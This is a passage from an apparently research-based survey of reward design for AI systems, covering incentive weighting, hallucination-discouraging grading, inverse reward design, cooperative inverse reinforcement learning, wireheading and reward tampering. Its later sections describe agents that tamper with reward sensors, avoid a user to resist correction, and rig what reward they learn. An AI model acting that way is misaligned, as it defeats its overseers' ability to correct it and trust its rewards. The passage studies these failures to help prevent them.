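The student studies if the test's share is between one third and two thirds, because only studying raises both scores. Suppose past records, from before anyone cheated, show that the test is the much better measure of what students know. A teacher who wanted the best estimate might give it an 80% share, and the student would start cheating. A 50% share would estimate knowledge less accurately on the old records but lead to more learning.

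If an hour of studying added only 1 to each score, a student could get the same scores in 40 minutes, by cheating for 20 and copying for 20. Kleinberg and Raghavan prove that no grading rule can then make the student study, as long as higher scores never lower the grade. They also prove that whenever any such rule produces the desired effort, a simple weighted sum does too. So if no set of weights works, a more complicated formula won't either, and the teacher has to change what the scores measure, perhaps by supervising the test to make cheating harder.

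The same reasoning suggests that developers should combine graders with different flaws. Suppose one trick gets a high score from a reward model, another gets a high score from an automatic test, and a good answer scores fairly well on both. Each grader alone would score a trick highest, but with balanced weights the good answer can get the highest combined score. Combining the graders doesn't help if a single trick scores high on both.

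Kleinberg and Raghavan assume that the designer knows how much each kind of effort raises each score, and that the agent finds the best response. A later paper, *Incentivizing Desirable Effort Profiles in Strategic Classification* (2025), relaxes part of this by allowing for agents who don't fully understand the scoring rule or don't know which actions affect which features.

### Agents that respond imperfectly

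A reward that works for a perfect optimizer can fail badly if the optimizer differs slightly from what the designer expected. *Robust Reward Design for Markov Decision Processes* (Wu, Ma and colleagues, 2024) gives an example from computer security, where a defender plants decoys to mislead an attacker.

The attacker can reach a target worth 3 or another worth 2. The defender may place a decoy on the way to the second target and make it look worth up to 1. The defender earns 1 if the attacker visits the decoy and 0 otherwise. If the decoy looks worth the full 1, both routes appear to be worth 3. The standard method assumes that the attacker will break the tie in the defender's favor, so it predicts a payoff of 1. But the attacker might as easily take the other route and leave the defender with 0.

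If the defender could make the decoy look worth 1.2, its route would look worth 3.2, and the tie would disappear. This also leaves a margin for error, because the attacker could undervalue the decoy by almost 0.2 and still choose it. Wu and colleagues look for rewards with such a margin and prove that they exist whenever the designer could get the best result under favorable tie-breaking without using the whole budget.

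A margin also helps when the agent sometimes picks an inferior option, as a policy trained with a KL penalty does. In the previous section's example with responses A and B, a lead of 0.2 with β = 0.1 still left the worse response with a 12% probability. A reward that scores the desired response only slightly above the alternative is therefore a weak incentive, even if the lead accurately measures how much better the response is.

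In *Admissible Policy Teaching through Reward Design*, Banihashem, Singla and colleagues (2022) set the stricter goal of finding the smallest change to a reward that makes every nearly optimal policy avoid certain forbidden actions. Suppose a proper solution earns a reward of 4, a forbidden shortcut earns 5, and the agent may choose any policy within 0.5 of the best. The smallest change, measured by the sum of squares, raises the proper solution's reward to 4.75 and lowers the shortcut's to 4.25.

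This calculation is easy if the agent's choice doesn't affect later situations, as when a language model's whole response counts as one action. Banihashem and colleagues prove that if the choice does affect them, even approximating the smallest change is NP-hard, so nobody knows an efficient method that works in all cases. The difficulty comes from the enormous number of acceptable policies the designer could aim for.

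The agent may also plan with a wrong model of its environment, as Sorg and colleagues' agent did in the dark room. *Contracting with an Agent under Model Mismatch* (2026) studies a principal who knows how the environment works and hires an agent who is mistaken about it. The principal starts with a list of possible mistakes, offers contracts that help reveal which one the agent is making, then adapts the payments to that mistake. The best contract depends on the agent's beliefs as well as the principal's goals, much as the best reward in the optimal reward problem depends on the learner.

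### Reward as an incomplete contract

While all of these designers know what they want, *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2018) considers designers who can't write it down. A complete contract would specify the agent's reward for every action in every possible situation, but real contracts almost never do. An agreement to deliver 100 pounds of peas next Tuesday for $200 looks complete, but it leaves open what should happen if a hurricane destroys the crop or the peas arrive rotten.

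Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield argue that reward functions have gaps for much the same reasons that contracts do. People can't think of every situation, and describing the rest takes time and money. A developer can't use a reward that nobody knows how to compute, just as a court can't enforce a term that depends on something nobody can verify. People also sometimes leave gaps on purpose because they expect to renegotiate the contract or revise the reward when they know more. Misspecified rewards are therefore "routine, predictable, and largely unavoidable," and the sensible goal is to design the best incomplete reward.

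One of Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield's suggestions comes from the economics of ownership. If an agent knows more about a project than the principal does, the principal can sell the project to the agent for a fixed sum. The agent then keeps all the profit, so it has every reason to run the project well. For an AI system, this would mean using the designer's true objective as the reward, which is what the estimate view recommends. They suggest moving in that direction by rewarding a system for broader results. For example, a system that tags photographs on a social network might also be rewarded for the network's growth and penalized for bad publicity.

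By contrast, Holmstrom and Milgrom suggest that when some results are hard to measure, it may be better to reward the measurable ones less than they deserve, or to leave some of them out of the reward altogether. For example, a developer who can easily reward a self-driving car for arriving quickly, but not for cooperating with other drivers, might reduce the reward for speed.

Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield's main argument is that implied terms fill the gaps in human contracts. Suppose a robot earns a reward for carrying boxes across a room, and a vase stands in its path. Nothing in the reward mentions vases, so the robot knocks it over. A person with the same contract would walk around it, because someone who breaks the vase may have to pay for it, lose the job, get a bad reputation or feel ashamed. People can also usually tell when the implied terms are different, for example if the boxes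 contain medical supplies that injured patients urgently need. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield conclude that AI systems will need a similar ability to predict which actions a community would condemn, and a reason to avoid them.

### An employee and a model in training

Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield also raise the objection that an employee already has interests of their own, which the employer has to pay them to put aside, whereas an AI system gets its goal from its designer. They reply that a conflict of interest still exists once the system's reward differs from what people want.

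The reply doesn't remove every difference. *Societal Frameworks Can Improve LLM Alignment* (Stanczak, Meade and colleagues, 2025) describes a language model as accepting or rejecting a contract, and counts it as a rejection when training fails to produce the desired output. This stretches the comparison too far, because a model that fails to learn has not turned down an offer. The training algorithm uses the score to change the model so that some responses become more likely, not to compensate the model for giving them. In this respect, training a model is more like breeding dogs than hiring workers. A breeder can keep the best retrievers for the next litter without giving any dog a reason to retrieve.

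Several parts of contract theory therefore have no clear counterpart in reward design. Developers don't have to offer a model enough to stop it from leaving, or compensate it for bearing risk. Wu and colleagues note that reward design typically doesn't involve moral hazard or adverse selection either. A developer can read a model's entire response, whereas an employer rarely sees everything an employee does. But the developer can read a response without knowing whether it is good, so the measurement problem remains. *Governing AI Agents* (2025), a study of agency law and economics, adds that AI agents are likely to have information that the people they work for lack.

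A version of Holmstrom and Milgrom's result holds even for a policy that has no interests, unlike an employee who dislikes extra work. Suppose a language model writes three kinds of programs equally often. The first passes every test but is unreadable, the second is readable but passes only 60% of the tests, and the third fails every test and is unreadable. The developer values a program at the share of tests it passes, plus 1 if it is readable, so the three kinds are worth 1, 1.6 and 0. The reward measures only the share of tests passed. The formula for KL-penalized training gives these results.

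| KL penalty β | Passes all tests, unreadable | Passes 60%, readable | Passes none, unreadable | Average value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 33% | 33% | 33% | 0.87 |
| 1 | 49% | 33% | 18% | 1.02 |
| 0.35 | 73% | 23% | 4% | 1.10 |
| 0.1 | 98% | 2% | 0% | 1.01 |

A moderate incentive gives the best result. A stronger one mostly replaces readable programs with unreadable ones. If readability were worth 3 instead of 1, the best β would rise to about 0.76, which means a weaker incentive. As with teachers, the incentive should be weaker when the unmeasured part matters more. Responses compete because their probabilities must add up to 1, just as a teacher's tasks compete for limited time.

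Like a worker who does some unpaid work, the model in the example writes readable programs before it receives any reward for them, and the KL penalty preserves some of that habit. If the model never wrote readable programs, the penalty would have no such habit to preserve, and the strongest incentive would be best. The argument for weak incentives therefore applies to a language model that already behaves fairly well, but not to an agent that starts out acting at random. The argument also fails if readability and passing tests don't compete. If the model also wrote readable programs that passed every test, strong training would keep them alongside the unreadable ones.

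*Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation* (2026) applies Holmstrom and Milgrom's theory to AI more formally. It argues that the theory suits AI especially well because the structure of the performance measure is much more transparent there than in human jobs.

Frankel and Kartik's result doesn't require an agent with interests either. They derive how an agent responds to the weight on the score by assuming it balances benefits against costs, but they note that one can instead assume this response directly, as a description of behavior. The assumption is reasonable for a policy with a strong KL penalty, since halving the weight on the score then roughly halves how far the policy moves toward high-scoring responses. It fails if the policy simply maximizes its reward, or if the developer trains it with GRPO, whose normalization cancels the change in weight.

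Their advice is also harder to apply to training, which is supposed to improve the responses, because the agents' efforts in their model never improve anything but the score. It fits a public benchmark better. Suppose a company uses a benchmark to choose among finished models, and some developers have trained their models for it more than others have. The company will choose better if it commits to giving the benchmark somewhat less weight than past results seem to justify, at least if it is an important enough customer for developers to respond to its choices. A small customer can't influence developers this way and should use the best current estimate.

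Kleinberg and Raghavan's theorems carry over most easily, because they only concern which behavior earns the highest score within a fixed budget, whether a student wants the grade or an algorithm searches for it. If a policy can always get a higher score by replacing good work with a trick that takes less effort, no reweighting of the same measurements will make good work score highest. The positive half of the theory is less secure, because balanced weights guarantee that studying scores highest, but a policy might not find the highest-scoring behavior during training, as the results on reward variance showed.

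Implied contract terms carry over least well to an optimizer. An employee avoids knocking over the vase because of conscience, reputation and the law, which all exist outside the contract. An optimizer that only raises the score has none of these constraints. A language model is trained on a lot of text about broken vases and how people react to them, so it may well start out avoiding the vase. But if knocking it over raises the score, training will gradually remove that habit unless a penalty or another part of the reward preserves it.

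So far the score has acted on the model through training. Companies may also offer incentives to a finished model, for instance by promising an AI assistant more memory or a longer engagement if it performs well. *Incentive-Responsive Agents* (2026), a framework for long-lived personal assistants, points out that a contract is an incentive only if the agent's policy can act on it. Economic models assume that the agent will respond in its own best interest, while this framework measures how much the agent's behavior changes when the terms change. An employer can safely assume that an employee will respond somewhat to pay, but a finished model may behave the same whatever it is offered.

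## How should answers be graded so that a model admits uncertainty?

An exam that gives one point for a right answer and nothing for anything else records correctness exactly, but it also rewards guessing, because a blank scores the same as a mistake. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, argue that developers mostly grade language models this way. They asked the model DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday three times, telling it to respond only if it knew, and it gave three different wrong dates.

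Researchers call such plausible falsehoods *hallucinations*. Kalai and colleagues trace them partly to the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. A model can't work out a person's birthday from general patterns. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear only once, Kalai and colleagues expect the model to get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong at that stage. Later training could teach it to answer "I don't know", but the usual grading discourages that answer.

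### Why guessing pays

Suppose a model has a 30% chance of being right. Under the usual grading, a guess earns 0.3 points on average and "I don't know" earns 0. The guess wins whenever the chance is above zero. If a wrong answer costs L points and abstaining still earns 0, a guess with probability p of being right earns

p − (1 − p)L,

which is positive only if p is above L/(1 + L). A penalty of 3 therefore sets the break-even point at 75%. The 30% guess now earns 0.3 − 0.7 × 3 = −1.8, so abstaining is better.

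| Penalty for an error | Break-even confidence | Guess with a 30% chance | Guess with an 80% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0.3 | 0.8 |
| 1 | 50% | −0.4 | 0.6 |
| 3 | 75% | −1.8 | 0.2 |
| 9 | 90% | −6.0 | −1.0 |

Some national exams penalize wrong answers, but few AI benchmarks do. Of the ten popular benchmarks that Kalai and colleagues examined, nine give no credit for "I don't know". The tenth gives some credit, but possibly less than it gives an answer with factual errors.

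The grading can change which model looks better. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, tested two OpenAI models on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions. The older model, o4-mini, got 20.6% right and 76.8% wrong. GPT-5-mini got 16.0% right and 20.8% wrong, and gave no answer to the rest. o4-mini is more accurate, but with a penalty of 1 point per wrong answer, its average score would be −0.56, against −0.05 for GPT-5-mini.

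A defender of the estimate view can say that the usual grade accurately measures something other than the objective. OpenAI's 2025 guidelines for its models ranked a right answer above no answer, and no answer above a wrong one, so giving the last two the same grade misrepresents the objective. This seems right, but the ranking doesn't determine how large the penalty for a wrong answer should be. Kalai and colleagues point out that inventing an elevator's capacity limit does more harm than inventing the meaning of an acronym.

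### Stating the penalty in the question

They propose writing the scoring rule into each question, an approach they call an *open rubric*. A model can then guess when errors carry no penalty and abstain when the penalty is high. They tested this on four leading models of the time, along with a simple method for reducing hallucinations in which the model answers twice and abstains if the answers disagree.

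Under ordinary grading, this technique lowered the accuracy of all four models. Gemini 3 Pro, for example, fell from 71% to 61%. When the question included a rubric equivalent to a penalty of 1, the technique raised all four scores; GPT-5's rose from 0.18 to 0.30. Scores also rose slightly with a stated penalty of zero, but there the researchers had the model pick the better of its two answers instead of abstaining, so that result doesn't show that a model can abstain without lowering its score.

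Stating the penalty was not enough by itself. Without the technique, all four models scored below zero at penalties of 3 and 9, so they would have scored higher by answering "I don't know" every time. *I-CALM* (2026) also puts payoffs in the prompt without changing the model. A developer probably has to train a model to respond properly to the stakes.

### Paying for an honest number

A penalty only gives the model a reason to reveal whether its confidence is above a threshold. To learn the confidence itself, the developer can ask the model to state it as a number q along with the answer, then score q once the correct answer is known. The scoring rule is *proper* if a model whose answer has probability p of being right gets its best expected score by stating q = p.

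The *Brier score*, which dates from a 1950 paper on weather forecasts, is the squared distance between the stated confidence and the outcome, with 1 for right and 0 for wrong. Lower is better. Its expected value is

p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = p − 2pq + q² = (q − p)² + p(1 − p).

The last term doesn't depend on q, and the square is zero only when q = p, so only stating the true probability minimizes the expected penalty. A model with a 30% chance of being right has an expected penalty of 0.21 if it states 30%, and 0.57 if it states 90%.

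Some penalties that look sensible lack this property. Without the squaring, the expected penalty for the same model is 0.3 + 0.4q, which is lowest at q = 0, so the model would do best to state 0% confidence. A model with a 70% chance of being right would do best to state 100%.

The Brier score rewards a model for stating its confidence honestly, but not for answering correctly. If an answer has probability p of being correct, a model that reports p has an expected penalty of p(1 − p), which is zero when the answer is certain to be wrong. A model can therefore earn a perfect score by giving a nonsense answer and accurately stating a confidence of 0. Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration*, trained a small Qwen model on the Brier score alone. Its accuracy fell to almost zero on all four of their datasets.

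### Correctness plus a Brier term

Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, combine the two scores. With c = 1 for a right answer and c = 0 for a wrong one, the reward is

c − (q − c)².

The correctness term doesn't depend on q, so honesty is still the best policy for any given answer. An honest model then earns, on average,

p − p(1 − p) = p².

Since p² rises with p, the model also does best to give its most likely answer. If it thinks one answer has a 60% chance of being right and another has a 30% chance, the first earns 0.36 on average and the second 0.09, while a deliberate mistake earns 0. "I don't know" also earns 0 if the grader counts it as wrong. This reward therefore trains the model to give its best guess and say how uncertain it is, rather than to abstain.

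Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on 20,000 questions from HotpotQA, a dataset whose questions require combining facts from several paragraphs. For two-thirds of the questions, they removed one or both of the paragraphs needed for the answer. They trained other copies of the model on 15,000 mathematics problems. The table compares their reward with the ordinary right-or-wrong reward, using the calibration error defined earlier. Here, that error is calculated from the model's confidence in its own answers.

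| Trained on | Tested on | Accuracy, ordinary reward | Accuracy, with Brier term | Calibration error, ordinary reward | Calibration error, with Brier term |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | HotpotQA | 63.0% | 62.1% | 0.37 | 0.03 |
| HotpotQA | Six other datasets | 53.9% | 56.2% | 0.46 | 0.21 |
| Mathematics | Mathematics | 72.9% | 72.7% | 0.26 | 0.10 |
| Mathematics | Five other datasets | 52.5% | 50.9% | 0.49 | 0.25 |

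The extra term reduced accuracy little or not at all on the kind of question used in training, and it made the stated confidence far more reliable. The comparison somewhat overstates the method's advantage, because the ordinary model had never practiced stating its confidence. A second model, trained to predict whether the ordinary model's answers were right, reached a calibration error of 0.07 on HotpotQA, but this approach requires the developer to run two large models. Prompting the ordinary model to analyze its uncertainty lowered the error only from 0.37 to 0.34, so most of the gain came from the reward.

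On unfamiliar questions an error of 0.21 is still large, and the model sometimes gave high confidence to answers that contradict each other.

Work from 2026 supports the finding about accuracy. In Tan and colleagues' tests with a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model, accuracy with the combined reward stayed within about two percentage points of accuracy with the ordinary one at every level of difficulty. In *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets*, He, He and colleagues (2026) used the method to train two Qwen3 models. Across eight benchmarks, the smaller model got 57.4% right, against 58.2% with the ordinary reward, and the larger one got 64.2%, against 64.0%. *RL-ARC* (2026) extends the method by also using the model's stated confidence in its reasoning.

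### When being right costs points

The result depends on the weight of the Brier term. Suppose a developer doubles it. A model that honestly states 10% confidence then earns 1 − 2 × 0.81 = −0.62 if it is right and −0.02 if it is wrong. On average, an honest model earns 2p² − p, which is negative whenever p is below 50%. On any question that hard, it would earn more by deliberately giving a wrong answer and stating zero confidence.

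Tan and colleagues observed this in training. On their version of HotpotQA, doubling the Brier term lowered accuracy from 63% to 53% on easy questions and from 20% to 10% on hard ones, where the theory predicts the most damage. Accuracy fell to almost zero on a set of difficult mathematics problems but barely changed on an easier set, so a developer who tested only on the easier set would have missed the problem.

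The other well-known proper rule, the logarithmic score, gives log q for a right answer and log(1 − q) for a wrong one, where q is the model's stated confidence. As q approaches zero, the penalty on a right answer grows without limit. Damani and colleagues prove that, as a result, no fixed reward for correctness is large enough to make the most likely answer the best choice in every case. A large enough reward does exist for any bounded rule, such as the Brier score.

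The exact condition is that, at every stated confidence, a right answer must earn at least as much as a wrong one. A developer can make the logarithmic score meet this condition by giving it less weight and not allowing confidences very close to zero. Tan and colleagues tried a weight of about 0.19, and accuracy held up. The condition also allows an unlimited penalty for confident errors, since that never makes a wrong answer more attractive. One reward of this kind still lowered accuracy on the easiest group of the difficult mathematics problems from 53% to 33%, although deliberate mistakes could not have earned more. The theorem describes the behavior that earns the most reward, which training may not find.

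### One threshold or all of them

The Brier reward turns out to be a sum of the penalties from the start of this section. Multiply the points for a threshold t by 1 − t, so that a right answer earns 1 − t, a wrong one loses t, and abstaining still earns 0. The break-even confidence is still t. Now treat a stated confidence of q as a decision to answer at every threshold below q and abstain at the rest. Adding up the points over all thresholds gives q − q²/2 for a right answer and −q²/2 for a wrong one. Twice these amounts are

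1 − (1 − q)² and −q²,

which is exactly the reward that Damani and colleagues use. Stating a confidence is like taking the same quiz under every possible penalty at once.

Rewarding a model for how well it states its confidence still requires a judgment about which errors are worse, because the designer must decide how much weight to give each confidence threshold. Tan and colleagues prove that other weightings also give a model the highest expected reward for choosing the most likely answer and reporting its confidence honestly. A perfect learner would behave the same way under all of these weightings, but their trained models did not. Rewards that punish slight overconfidence less than slight underconfidence generally produced more overconfident models. A designer can therefore choose among these weightings according to whether overconfidence or underconfidence would do more harm.

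Some users would rather set a threshold and receive either an answer or an abstention. An earlier project trained a model on randomly chosen thresholds, with the matching penalties, but the model abstained about equally often whatever the threshold. He and colleagues traced the failure largely to GRPO's division by the standard deviation, which cancels the size of the penalty when a group contains only two kinds of outcome, such as errors and abstentions. Most groups contained only one or two kinds, so the penalty's size had almost no effect on training.

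Without the division, the largest penalties made training unstable. Multiplying all the points by 1 − t from the outset avoided this, but the model again barely responded to the threshold, even though the scaling doesn't change which behavior is best. He and colleagues therefore start with the full penalties and shrink them gradually. As the stated target rose from 10% to 90%, their smaller model's abstentions rose from about 19% to 49%, and the accuracy of its remaining answers rose from about 68% to 81%, short of the 90% target. On SimpleQA, which tests obscure facts, it fell short of its targets by 38 percentage points on average, barely better than the 39 points for a model trained with the ordinary reward.

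### What the grader has to know

All these methods need a person or program that can identify correct answers. Damani and colleagues kept only mathematics problems with numerical answers, because errors in automatic checking can destabilize training. Tan and colleagues warn that such errors can also distort the confidence a model learns to state. If a checker rejects one correct answer in ten, a model that is always right scores best by stating 90% confidence.

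A checker that accepts wrong answers does more damage. Suppose a model can give an answer that has a 70% chance of being right, or a persuasive falsehood that the checker accepts 80% of the time. If the checker always recognizes the right answer, the expected rewards are 0.7² = 0.49 and 0.8² = 0.64, so the model does best to give the falsehood and state 80% confidence. The proof still holds, but p is now the probability that the checker will approve. Kalai and colleagues note that language models used to grade other models' answers sometimes accept long, incorrect solutions, even in mathematics.

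Many useful answers are not simply right, wrong or "I don't know." A biography may contain forty correct statements and one false one, and a doctor may reasonably name the most likely diagnosis while ordering a test for another. Someone has to decide how much credit such answers deserve before any of these rules can reward a model for answering honestly.

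## Can a system treat its reward as evidence about what people want?

The person who sets a reward will sometimes get it wrong. In the methods described so far, training then pushes the system toward behavior that earns the mistaken reward. A system that plans could instead consider why someone chose that reward. For example, if a robot's reward doesn't account for lava, its designer may not mind the robot touching lava, or she may not have expected it to encounter any.

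*Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli et al., 2017) develops this idea with the example of an engineer, Alice, whose robot has to reach a target quickly and stay off the grass where possible. She tests the robot on maps of grass and dirt, and chooses a reward that makes it behave well on those maps. Alice is following the incentive view, but the robot uses her reward as evidence to estimate what she wants.

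### From the chosen reward back to the goal

The reward for a path ξ is a weighted sum w·φ(ξ), where φ(ξ) counts features such as squares of grass, dirt and lava, and the weights w say how much each is worth. Let w* be Alice's true weights, w̃ the weights she writes down, and M̃ the training environment. The first step is a model of Alice:

P(w̃ | w*, M̃) ∝ exp(β · E[w*·φ(ξ)]),

where ξ is the path of a robot that follows w̃ in M̃. She is more likely to write a reward if the behavior it produces in training is good by her true weights. Here β measures her skill at designing rewards and has nothing to do with the KL penalty. If β is zero, she picks at random.

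The second step inverts the model with Bayes' rule:

P(w* | w̃, M̃) ∝ P(w̃ | w*, M̃) · P(w*).

Suppose the training map has a dirt route and a shorter grass route, and Alice can write a reward that sends the robot along either. If she dislikes grass, the dirt route is worth 3 more to her than the grass route. If she doesn't mind grass, the dirt route is worth 1 less because it is longer. With β = 1, she writes the dirt-route reward with probability 95% in the first case and 27% in the second. A robot that initially considers both cases equally likely and receives the dirt-route reward should assign a probability of 0.95/(0.95 + 0.27) = 78% to her disliking grass.

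The training map has no lava, so Alice's true weight for lava doesn't affect how good the training behavior is. Her choice of reward is therefore equally likely under every possible weight, and the robot's beliefs about lava don't change, even if that reward explicitly gives lava a weight of zero.

The exact calculation takes a lot of computation because the first formula compares Alice's reward with every other reward she could have written, and each comparison requires solving a planning problem. One shortcut is for the robot to compute how it would behave in training under her reward, then treat that behavior as if she had demonstrated it β times.

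The third step is to plan cautiously. Uncertainty has no effect on a robot that maximizes expected reward, because maximizing expected reward is the same as maximizing the reward with average weights. Suppose each step gives a reward of −1 and crossing a lava square adds −10, 0 or +10 with equal probability.

| Route | Lava adds −10 | Lava adds 0 | Lava adds +10 | Average | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
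| Four steps, one of them on lava | −14 | −4 | +6 | −4 | −14 |
| Eight steps around the lava | −8 | −8 | −8 | −8 | −8 |

The average favors the lava and the worst case favors the detour. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues therefore draw a set of weights from the robot's beliefs and choose the path with the best worst case:

maximize over paths ξ: min over sampled w of w·φ(ξ).

This rule depends on the zero point of the scores, which had also caused trouble with human comparisons. If one of two actions scores zero under every candidate reward, the robot will choose it unless the other action is better under all of them. The researchers tried several zero points, and the robot's average behavior in training worked best. With that zero point, a very uncertain robot acts similarly to how it did in training.

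### The Lavaland experiment

"Inverse Reward Design" tested its method in a grid world called Lavaland. The training maps were 70% dirt and 30% grass, while the test maps also had lava on 5% of their squares. The paper compared how often a robot entered lava when it used inverse reward design and when it maximized the written reward literally.

In the simplest version, the robot had a separate feature for lava, which never appeared in training. In another, it had two sensors that always agreed in training, but in the test, one read lava as grass and the other read it as the target. A robot that took the reward literally could drive onto the lava and count it as a success. Inverse reward design allowed for the possibility that Alice could equally have put her weights on the other sensor, so the robot preferred a target that both sensors recognized.

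Two harder versions had no lava feature. The robot received 50 numbers describing each square, and the intended reward was 1 for the target, 0.1 for dirt and −0.2 for grass. In one version, the researchers fitted a linear reward to 1,000 examples of the three known terrains. In the other, they trained a classifier to name the terrain and rewarded the robot according to the name.

Inverse reward design reliably avoided the lava with the separate features, and did about as well with the linear reward. Every method did worse with the classifier, which could only label lava as dirt, grass or target and had a fair chance of labeling at least one lava square on a map as the target.

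These results show that the inference can work when its assumptions hold. The researchers simulated the designer, so the experiment doesn't test whether real designers choose rewards as the model assumes. The robot's caution would also make it avoid unfamiliar things that are good, such as a pot of gold, just as it avoids lava. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues expect that asking the designer about unfamiliar things will be key to solving this problem.

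### Learning from a partner

The year before, Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, had proposed a setting in which the person stays involved. Ordinary inverse reinforcement learning infers a person's reward from behavior, assuming that the person acts well by that reward. The cooperative version is a game in which a human and a robot receive the same reward,

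R(s, a_H, a_R; θ),

which depends on the state, both players' actions and the human's preferences θ. Only the human knows θ. The robot's aim is to maximize her reward, so if it learns that she wants coffee, it should bring her some rather than start wanting coffee itself.

In one example, a woman makes two office supplies, after which a robot makes 90 paperclips, 90 staples or 50 of each. A paperclip is worth θ to her and a staple 1 − θ. Suppose θ is 0.49. If she ignored the robot, she would make two staples, worth 1.02, instead of one of each, worth 1.00. A robot that expected this would learn only that θ is below 0.5, so it would act on the average of the remaining possibilities, 0.25, and make 90 staples, worth 45.9. If she makes one of each, the robot makes 50 of each, worth 50. She loses 0.02 on the supplies she makes but gains 4.1 on the robot's.

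In the optimal solution, she makes one of each whenever θ is between about 0.45 and 0.55. Her choice is therefore partly a message to the robot, like the praise and scolding of the people who trained virtual dogs. A robot will misread it if it assumes she chose what would be best if she were acting alone.

The game is hard to solve because the robot has to plan for every θ it considers possible. *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues, 2018) reduced the computation by an exponential factor and removed the assumption that the human is perfectly rational. The largest test so far is in *AssistanceZero* (Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues, 2025), which trained an assistant to help a player build a house in a version of Minecraft. Only the player could see the plan, which was one of more than 10^400 possibilities.

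PPO, the standard algorithm, produced an assistant that built almost nothing. Most of its early guesses about where to put blocks were wrong and reduced its reward, so it learned to stop guessing. Laidlaw and colleagues instead trained a network to predict the plan and the player's next actions, and a search procedure used these predictions to choose the assistant's moves. With this assistant, a simulated player needed 179 building actions instead of 245. Human participants rated its helpfulness 3.1 out of 5, compared with 4.0 for an expert human assistant and 1.7 for a system trained to imitate one.

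### Reward as data about an unknown utility

An agent could also learn what people want from an ordinary stream of rewards. *Learning What to Value* (Dewey, 2011) describes an agent that assigns probabilities to many possible utility functions, each of which rates every outcome, and updates those probabilities as it gains experience. The essay *Value learners & wireheading* explains that the agent evaluates each possible future with the probabilities it would hold if that future came about. The agent can therefore sometimes make a future look better by changing the evidence it will receive there.

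Everitt and Hutter (2016), in *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning*, proved that an agent that learns what people want by treating its reward as evidence is no safer than an ordinary reinforcement learner. If the agent receives a reward r in state s and takes it as accurate, it rules out every utility function except those with u(s) = r. Its expected utility is then r, so maximizing expected utility is the same as maximizing expected reward. An agent that can tamper with its reward sensor will do so, which researchers call *wireheading*.

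In their example, a chess-playing agent thinks there is a two-thirds chance that losing is worth −1 and a one-third chance that it is worth +1. Losing therefore has an expected utility of −1/3, which is worse than a neutral position, worth 0. But if the agent could lose and also make its sensor report a reward of 1, it would conclude that losing is certainly worth +1, so this plan has an expected utility of 1.

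Everitt and Hutter's remedy is to allow only actions for which two predictions agree. One is how likely the agent thinks each reward is, and the other is how likely that reward should be given its beliefs about utility. If the agent loses with the sensor fixed at 1, the first prediction gives a reward of 1 a probability of 100% and the second gives it one-third, so the constraint forbids the plan. For the remaining actions, the agent's objective becomes

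V(a) = Σ P(s | a) · P(u) · u(s),

summed over states and utility functions. The agent judges outcomes by its present beliefs, but it can still learn from the reward it actually receives.

In a simulation with 20 states, an ordinary learner always chose a state with a false reward of 3. The constrained agent's permitted states were nearly always those with an honest sensor. The proof covers only one action followed by one reward, and it assumes that the two predictions agree whenever the sensor is honest. How to guarantee this agreement in a complicated system remains an open question.

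### When changing the reward pays

*Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2021) examines more generally when an agent gains by interfering with the process that produces its reward. The agent gains only if it can influence the process and doing so raises whatever it maximizes. A designer can therefore remove the incentive by changing what the agent maximizes, without blocking every way of interfering.

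In their grid world, the user wants diamonds in a goal area, but the agent's reward function mistakenly gives +1 for rocks and −1 for diamonds. Visiting the user corrects the mistake. The agent can also change either number by stepping on a special square.

| Agent | What it maximizes | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary learner | The rewards it will receive | Sets both numbers to +1 and collects rocks and diamonds |
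| Current-reward agent that foresees changes | Its present reward function, knowing that a correction would change its later behavior | Avoids the user and collects rocks |
| Current-reward agent that ignores changes | Its present reward function, planning as if it will never change | Leaves the numbers alone, doesn't avoid the user, and collects diamonds once corrected |
| Direct learner | The reward the user intended, with the correction as evidence | Visits the user at once, then collects diamonds |

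The second agent doesn't seek a higher number, but it may still resist correction, because a corrected agent would stop collecting rocks. The third doesn't resist correction, but has no incentive to seek it either. Only the direct learner, which applies the idea behind cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, has an incentive to find out what the user wants. Everitt and colleagues warn that an agent with this incentive might also interrogate the user by force.

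An agent can also give the reward function false inputs without changing the function itself. For example, a self-driving car might exploit a GPS bug that makes it appear to have arrived. Everitt and colleagues suggest applying the reward function to the agent's beliefs about the world instead of its latest observations. A false GPS reading would then gain the car nothing if its beliefs still correctly placed it in the garage. This works only if the reward function can interpret those beliefs correctly.

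### Steering what the agent learns

An agent that acts while it is still learning its reward may influence what it learns. Armstrong (2015) warned in *Motivated Value Selection* that an agent's existing values affect how willing it is to learn new ones. Armstrong, Leike and colleagues (2020), in *Pitfalls of Learning a Reward Function Online*, illustrate the problem with a child who asks a parent which career to pursue and accepts the first answer as final. The mother will say banker, and the father will say doctor. Success as a banker brings a reward of 10, and success as a doctor brings a reward of 1. A child who wants the highest reward asks the mother, even if asking her lowers the reward by 1 in either career.

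A learning process is *riggable* if the agent's actions can change which reward function it should expect to learn. In one grid-world test, an agent could ask either parent whether it should be rewarded for banking or for medicine. The agent knew both would say doctor, but as long as it asked neither, its reward was an equal mixture of the rewards for the two careers. It avoided both parents and took the banker's money, which was worth 4.9 by the mixed reward after the cost of moving. Asking the father first would have left it with 0.7.

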